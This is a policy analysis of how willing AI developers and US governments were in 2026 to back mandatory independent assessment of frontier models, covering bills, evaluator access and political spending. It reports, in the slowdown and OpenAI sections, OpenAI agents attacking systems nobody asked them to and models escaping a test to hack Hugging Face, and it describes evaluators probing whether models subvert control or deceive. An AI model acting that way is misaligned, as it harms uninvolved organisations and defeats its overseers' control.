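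The amendments test works only when the amendments hurt the company. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Before Anthropic changed its position, the bill's author had accepted several changes the company wanted. This shows that Anthropic was willing to support a version closer to its preferences, but not what it would have done if the bill had moved further from them.

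A testing law works as intended if it burdens a supporter's rival because the rival's models are dangerous, whatever the supporter's motives. The worry is that a law could burden the rival for being small or new.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont helped to regulate a danger it was producing. It was the world's largest maker of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard, but it opposed most regulation for the next decade.

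| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports international limits on CFCs |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production and use by the end of the century |
| 4 March 1988 | DuPont's chairman refuses a request from three senators to stop production |
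| 15 March 1988 | An international scientific panel reports ozone losses over the northern hemisphere |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs |
| June 1990 | Governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

The dates don't fit well with the popular account that DuPont backed a ban because it had substitutes ready to sell. In 1986, DuPont supported limits rather than a ban, and it expected to need about five more years to develop the substitutes. In early March 1988, it was still refusing to stop production. It reversed that decision twenty days later, after the scientific evidence had changed but too soon for its commercial interests to have changed much.

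Profit still mattered to DuPont, which was well placed to make the substitutes. They would cost much more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them until regulation removed the cheaper product. Like a company in the two-firm game, DuPont also had good reason to prefer international limits, because American limits alone would have let foreign producers take its sales.

DuPont does fairly well on the three tests. The Montreal Protocol restricted the largest producer's own product, and governments enforced it, partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. When governments tightened it, DuPont accepted a faster end to CFCs but argued for a long transition away from HCFCs, substitutes it sold that damage ozone less. However, CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. Frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so a strict rule could cost them far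 more.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, each depending on more actors than the one before:

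1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Only the first step was unconditional. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which suggests that his willingness to coordinate was conditional. He also needed the government for a legal reason. In June, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, might prevent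 one.

Other company heads replied within days. Huamani and Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, report these positions:

| Person | Position |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, and promised access for outside evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Agreed, and had earlier suggested that competitors test each other's models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction, but said the details needed work |
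| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed deliberate pacing, but not under the control of a few companies |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposed a coordinated slowdown; each company should make its own models safe |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed new laws, because market forces were enough |

Several of them had money at stake. Anthropic was buying data-centre capacity from Musk's company, and Nvidia sells chips, which a slower race might need fewer of. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic itself was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and proof of Amodei's sincerity would not answer that objection.

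Zuckerberg argued that companies already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. In the two-firm game, this would mean that the expected penalty for rushing is already above 1. That might be true for ordinary accidents. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, so liability is least effective at deterring the worst risks.

The companies accepted some outside enforcement in principle. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. Such a law would bind Anthropic, but in the same message she also asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would burden foreign rivals. On 15 September OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal requirement for outside assessment, according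 to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Because it backed only parts of the act, OpenAI could still oppose the duties that would burden it most. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. If he meant it, OpenAI attached fewer conditions to taking some safety steps than to slowing down.

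Neither of the two leading governments offered to supply the missing condition. President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Asked about the essay, which also called for continued limits on chip sales to China, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering" and said that all parties should work together. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. A voluntary accord imposes no fine, so companies will keep to it only if they expect cheating to hurt them in some other way,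 or if they already prefer to be careful when their rivals are.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. Amodei still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Pause campaigners should therefore not count him as a supporter, even though he has asked for a slowdown twice.

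### Leader, partner or target

An actor that creates the risk can lead reform if it would act before its rivals and does well on the three tests. Campaigners can then ask it to go first, publish what it learns and defend the rule before legislators. They still should not let it draft the rule alone, because even a sincere company tends to write a rule around methods it already uses.

A company that will support regulation only on some condition is better treated as a partner whose conduct has to be verified. Campaigners have to meet that condition, for instance by getting the bill to cover the company's rivals too. The company in turn has to accept checks it doesn't control. An agreement on evaluators should state what they can see, what they can publish without permission, and what happens if the company shuts them out. Rival governments should be treated the same way, since neither can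 simply trust the other's promise to slow down.

An actor that has the capacity to help but refuses, or that supports only rules that burden others, becomes a target of pressure. Customers, staff, investors, courts and legislators can make rushing less attractive. The pressure has to outweigh what the company gains from rushing, or the company will accept it and keep rushing.

The same company can be a leader, a partner or a target, depending on what campaigners want. Based on the positions Amodei took in 2026, Anthropic could be a leader on admitting outside evaluators and a partner on slowing the pace of development. Campaigners who wanted a complete pause would have to treat it as a target.

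## AI developers assessed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) all build frontier models, so a law on frontier models would bind them all. This section judges them against the same change as the earlier examples, in which Congress acts by the end of 2027 to require independent assessment of frontier models before release. Any of the five could invite assessors in now, but getting Congress to require assessment of every developer is much harder.

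### What a developer can deliver

The companies' greatest strength is their knowledge. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" in which a model works through a problem before answering. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI inside the company. But METR needed the developers' approval to disclose any non-public information.

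Companies can also draft bills. In 2026 Anthropic turned its policy proposals into legislative text and gave it to a small number of congressional offices. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said policymakers had wanted to know what the ideas would look like as a bill. OpenAI has been preparing on a similar scale. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the company was hiring as efforts to regulate AI intensified around the country. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, and his team had been stockpiling proposals since August for release after the November elections.

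Both companies can evidently get lawmakers to listen. Lehane announced OpenAI's support for federal audits at a roundtable with lawmakers, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive company in bipartisan talks on the Senate Commerce Committee. But this access does not secure a majority, and the same article's headline emphasized that Congress was far from agreement.

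Developers can move fast when they don't need anyone's vote. Amodei promised on 12 September to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic announced 33 days later that a team was at work. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations 65 days after Altman's matching promise. Such practices can make a later law easier to pass, because legislators can see that assessment is workable and roughly what it involves.

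No company can vote for a bill, impose rules on its rivals, fine them for violations, or give a regulator the power to block releases. OpenAI says it will work on industry standards "with or without government support", but these would be voluntary. The five companies can therefore push for regulation only as a campaign group does, though with a great deal of money, expertise and access. Their capacity is probably higher than that of most campaigners and well below that of a committee chair. They may be better at weakening a bill than at getting one passed, since a bill can fail at many points.

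### Where the companies stood on named bills

The table keeps to positions on particular measures and leaves out general calls for regulation.

| Date | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic endorsed it |
| 3 June 2026 | SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | OpenAI supported all three |
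| August 2026 | SB 53 | OpenAI asked California to strengthen it |
| 2026 | Massachusetts proposal for outside evaluation every four months | Anthropic split from OpenAI and Google |
| 9 September 2026 | The same Massachusetts legislation | OpenAI said it supported the independent audits |
| 9 September 2026 | California's SB 813 (independent assessors), AB 1405 (AI auditors), AB 1864 (gene-synthesis screening) and SB 1119 (children and chatbots) | OpenAI endorsed all four |
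| 15 September 2026 | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI backed the requirement for independent audits |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's own draft federal bill | Anthropic promised to revise it after it leaked |

The Massachusetts rows concern a state Senate proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with other large technology firms over the proposal. Anthropic presumably supported it. OpenAI's apparent opposition does not necessarily contradict its statement of 9 September, because a company can favour audits and still object to having one every four months, or to having a state decide who carries them out. OpenAI has said that it would rather have Congress require them. It may also have changed its mind, as it had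 on other bills that year.

### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI's message on regulation has changed a lot in a short time. In March 2025, Axios (2025) reported that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. In May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought AI companies needed "light regs" and government contracts, according to a summary by Axios (2026). A few weeks later, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported three state laws on frontier safety and a federal framework in which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models.

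OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had once fought (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said that the state's framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

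On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety regulation before it adjourned. He wanted common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, rules on reporting incidents, and compulsory monitoring for models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

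Several facts suggest that OpenAI is willing to support regulation. The duties would fall on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, which includes OpenAI, and Lehane exempted start-ups and small developers. One of the duties he supported was prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a developer's models break through. OpenAI had just failed in that way, so the rule would have applied to it. The company followed up six days later by backing the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, and in November it planned what VandeHei and Allen call "a more aggressive congressional drive" for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. A months-long plan with specific requests of Congress looks more like a sustained attempt than a single speech does.

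The same evidence also supports a more sceptical reading. OpenAI endorsed the four California bills after they had passed the legislature, so its endorsement could influence only the governor. It may have come too late even for that on two of the bills, since Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two the day before, although Lehane's post describes all four as still on their way to him. Lehane also said only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves the company to decide which bills qualify. The June agenda supports preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter, once a comprehensive federal framework exists, so OpenAI's support for the states is meant to be temporary. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying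 is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, takes the sceptical view that the companies' real concern is which level of government makes the rules.

For the stated change, the wording of Lehane's request matters more than either reading of his motives. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI wanted Congress to require evaluation "gates" before deployment, among other things. But in Lehane's post, the gate is a safeguard that OpenAI introduced for its model Astra before using Astra more widely within the company. He did not ask Congress to make developers wait for an outside assessor before releasing a model. OpenAI has therefore moved close to supporting compulsory assessment, but less clearly towards supporting assessment as a condition of release.

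The August request, the September post and the support for the FRONTIER Act probably follow from one decision to change course after the hack, so an assessor should treat them largely as one piece of evidence. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) gives somewhat more independent evidence, from OpenAI's negotiations over a law named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. But that law concerns the safety of chatbot users and puts its own pressures on the company. OpenAI is clearly more willing to press for mandatory audits than it was in early 2026. It is uncertain how long this will last, because OpenAI changed its position within months in response to the hack and could change it again once people forget about it.

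### Anthropic's leaked draft

The best evidence that Anthropic was willing to support regulation had always been that it asked for rules when other developers did not. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and many of the company's usual allies were appalled. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described the company as on the defensive after long being seen as the developer that promoted safety.

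The draft, last edited on 29 September, set thresholds of 10²⁵ for training compute and $500 million in revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Independent evaluators would periodically examine each developer and its frontier models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). They would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department if they found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

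People disagreed about how strong these checks would be in practice. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the main criticisms, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's reply at length.

| Issue | Under the draft | Criticism | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | They certify themselves, and developers may pay them as long as the fee does not depend on the result | They would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit | States should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators |
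| Threshold for blocking a model | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Too high | It came from Californian law, and is probably due for another look |
| Power to block | The Commerce Department asks a federal court, which can halt the model for 45 days | The court must consider the harm from blocking the model, but not the harm from leaving it available | Courts need a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power |
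| State law | Federal law overrides state laws on frontier safety and stops states suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Stopping a dangerous model could become harder than it is now | Anthropic will revise the wording |

Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so if the rules fell behind the technology, only Congress could update them. He thought some of the draft's provisions improved on the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

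On a favourable reading, Anthropic drafted a binding duty that would apply to itself, gave it to people who could enact it, and agreed to strengthen the text when critics found faults. A spokesperson said the draft contained proposals the company had openly advocated since June. Cimino added that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new for anyone to have put into legal language. He also said some members of Congress will not pass a safety law unless it limits regulation elsewhere, so a bill without preemption might have no chance.

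One reason for scepticism is that this was an opening offer. Negotiators usually ask for more than they expect to get, and Mowshowitz inferred that Anthropic would accept an even weaker compromise. Hashim also quotes him as saying that the company seemed more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Anthropic had reason to be afraid. Mowshowitz notes that the government had already shown, with Anthropic's model Fable 5, that it could take a model down first and argue about it later. The draft's court procedure would have protected developers against this, though Cimino said it would not replace the government's powers over national security and exports.

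Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. It is hard to tell from this promise whether Anthropic is willing to support regulation, because it was under pressure from people whose good opinion it needs, and an unwilling company might well have promised the same. A revised text with licensed evaluators and no limit on the states' power to suspend a model would be much stronger evidence of willingness.

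It is also unclear who at Anthropic wanted what. In early December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported Amodei as saying that he had not read the text, that the team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do, and that there had been mistakes in the process. If so, the draft is better evidence of what Anthropic's policy staff wanted than of what Amodei wanted. His November essay asked for a law with speed limits and evaluators inside the companies. But the policy staff are the ones who talk to Congress, and if Amodei did not read the bill his company was circulating, he had not made it much of a priority.

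It is easy to be unfair to Anthropic when comparing it with OpenAI, because the evidence about them differs. Anthropic's leaked draft shows what it asked for when it expected little scrutiny, while the evidence on OpenAI in 2026 is mostly blog posts and public statements. In 2022, OpenAI's private requests to the European Union were much less demanding than its public message. Until someone publishes the text that OpenAI's lobbyists are handing out now, Anthropic's draft is no evidence that OpenAI is more willing than Anthropic to support safety regulation.

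### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Google, Hassabis wants a standards body to test frontier models, but the company took the opposite side from Anthropic over Massachusetts. On a generous reading, Google may want national or industry-wide testing and dislike a separate regime in each state. On a less generous one, it may prefer a body the industry pays for to evaluators the law requires it to hire. Both readings are consistent with conditional willingness. Campaigners would learn more by asking Google's lobbyists, rather than Hassabis, which version of a federal audit rule the company would accept.

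Meta has been more consistent, rejecting both the EU code and a coordinated slowdown. This may be an honest view about who should be responsible for safety, or the view that burdens Meta least. Just before the November elections, VandeHei and Allen reported that Meta was strengthening its ties with Democrats, whom they expected to win the House. Those ties might make Meta more willing to negotiate over a bill, but they might equally help it block one. Neither outcome gives much reason to expect Meta to campaign for compulsory assessment, so its willingness is low.

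There is less evidence about xAI. Musk's idea of having competitors test each other's models would at least put knowledgeable people in charge of the tests. However, rivals are not independent of the industry, and they could use the tests to learn one another's secrets or delay one another's products. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code, but that is the chapter that matters for a forecast about safety law, so signing it counts modestly in the company's favour. Musk's agreement with Amodei's September essay should barely change an estimate based on xAI's incentives, because it commits him to nothing.

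### Money in the 2026 elections

AI money reached the 2026 congressional elections mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future as wanting light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network ran one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

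The donors were mostly individuals, though people often describe this as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. On the other side, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First. Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the gift as restricted to policy education.

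Brockman's money is good evidence of what he wants but weaker evidence of what OpenAI wants, because OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules while Brockman, its president, was funding a network that wants light ones. OpenAI and the network do agree on preemption, at least once a federal framework exists, and Brockman may have some influence over OpenAI's policy. If his gift counts against OpenAI's willingness, Amodei's has to count in Anthropic's favour, although $1 million is a small sum for the head of a frontier developer. Anthropic's own gift is stronger evidence of the company's willingness because the company itself made it. Restricting how a nonprofit spends one donation may not achieve much, since the nonprofit can spend that donation on education and other donors' money elsewhere.

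The published totals differ because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---:|---|
| About $100 million | The money Leading the Future had when it launched in August 2025 |
| $79 million | What AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle |
| $50.7 million | What the two networks spent on primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates |
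| $21.3 million | The part of the primary spending that concerned one candidate, Alex Bores |
| Just over $20 million | What Leading the Future had left afterwards |

Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a seat in the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total for the race, which he took from federal records.) The race accounted for about 42 per cent of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting a nominee who opposes safety laws. The spending may still have made other legislators afraid to sponsor such laws.

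The networks were more cautious after that. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending on safe seats can earn gratitude but doesn't change who sits in Congress. In its largest competitive race, two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to Annie Andrews. In a Fortune tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

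Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is too strong, because the candidate it spent the most on also lost, and Republicans it backed did badly too. The losses show that neither side can reliably buy the result it wants, even with eight-figure sums, though the candidates might have done worse without the money. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. An assessor should therefore be wary of inferring high capacity from the size of a network's funds.

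### Evaluators inside the companies

Letting outsiders in is riskier for a developer than making a statement, because they may find something embarrassing and publish it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of its internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

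OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each working within an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo were to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation.

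| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Who publishes | METR; Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions | The assessors themselves |
| What the company may do | Require redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| What assessors may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depends on it | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

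Anthropic's lack of a veto over its independent evaluators drew attention at first. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that the company would be unable to silence them. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can withhold without a veto. METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its broad conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

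Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and it concerns safety, since publishing the details could speed up the AI race. But a company would give the same reason if the evidence were merely embarrassing, and readers can't check which is the case. METR disclosed the redactions, described the missing evidence where it could, and identified the conclusions that relied on it. This lets legislators judge how much to trust the report, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had also been able to hide the redactions.

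At OpenAI, the problem arose earlier, over access. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the pilot fell short of Altman's promise but that people should still be glad of it, because OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible partners for valuable work.

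In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models would act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo had announced a study of training, testing and use inside the company, so if Meinke is right, the assessment would leave out most of what was planned. The favourable explanation is that the two sides misunderstood each other in the third week of a new arrangement and can still fix the problem. Still, the dispute became public only because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe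 the assessment's limits.

Anthropic's arrangement is stronger evidence of willingness, mainly because it gives evaluators broader access and began sooner. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting four organisations, which makes it harder for one friendly assessor to determine the outcome. Neither arrangement shows that the company would push for a law, but each gives it slightly more reason to support one. A developer that already pays for evaluators and risks their criticism has more to gain from a rule that makes its rivals do the same.

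### New owners and market pressure

All of this evidence concerns the people who run the companies now. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and investors who buy them may care more about revenue than about regulation. The company has tried to prepare for this. Fortune described the arrangement that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*:

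- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board.
- On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.
- The founders keep that vote even if they give away 80 per cent of their equity, as each has pledged to do.
- Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.
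- The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

Public shareholders will therefore have almost no formal control. If they dislike Anthropic's support for an assessment law, they can sell their shares but cannot vote the policy down, and nobody can take over the company by buying shares on the market. This protects the policy better than a chief executive's promise would, since a board chosen by ordinary investors could replace the chief executive. The founders' pledges may also help, because people who intend to give away most of their shares gain less personally from a high share price.

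Investors without a vote can still put pressure on a company. Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. If a rival released a better model while Anthropic's was waiting for an assessment, customers could leave within weeks, regardless of who elects the board. The founders might also decide, without pressure from investors, that supporting strict rules had become too expensive.

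The structure protects the founders' freedom to support or oppose regulation. Anthropic's staff circulated the weak draft bill before any public shareholder could have demanded it. The coming share sale may have influenced them, but it is unclear why a company so well shielded from investors would give in to them early. The more direct explanation is that the company has interests of its own, which its founders share.

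Meta has the same kind of protection, but the person in control is unwilling. Zuckerberg controls the company through shares with extra votes, so investors who wanted Meta to support an assessment law, perhaps because they feared the cost of a disaster, could not outvote him.

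## The United States government and the states assessed

A developer can let assessors into its own offices, but only a government can compel its rivals to do the same. In the United States, Congress and the president share that power with the states, which can pass laws governing companies that do business within their borders. The Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforce existing laws. As before, the change in question is a federal law, passed by the end of 2027, that requires independent assessment of frontier models before release.

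### The White House

President Trump nearly signed a stronger AI order than the one now in force. According to a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he rejected a draft on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft had a voluntary 90-day review period for new models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

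The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process in four steps:

1. The government measures how capable a model is at cyber operations, using a classified benchmark.
2. If the model passes a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, designates it a "covered frontier model".
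3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part, and the order states that it creates no mandatory licence. Trump could not lawfully have created one by himself. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a mandatory licence would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose a licence without such a statute.

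In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, identified several possible gaps in the order. Major developers might not take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also relied on existing budgets. Another gap is that the benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that was good at designing pathogens or evading its developer's control, but mediocre at hacking, would not qualify for review.

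The administration has been quick to get voluntary agreements. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The SI Force, the White House task force on AI, adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Seven weeks later it had dated promises from the six companies that had signed the September accord:

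| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping its promises |

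Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the promises remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release an unaudited model the next day without breaking its promise. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the question of enforcement before the White House released the accord.

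The White House therefore has high capacity to arrange voluntary assessment but, acting alone, almost none to make it compulsory. It matters to the federal law mainly because the president can veto it and can put pressure on Republicans in Congress. Its willingness to press for that law looks low. Trump turned down even a voluntary 90-day review, and he later dismissed the developers' own warnings as exaggerated. The accord shows that he will accept outside auditors when the companies agree to them, but that is a much smaller step than asking Congress to require them.

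### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used a licence requirement to take two AI models off the market. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

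The department most likely relied on its export regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the step unprecedented. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare that the government had used export controls on the chips that train AI models but never on a model.

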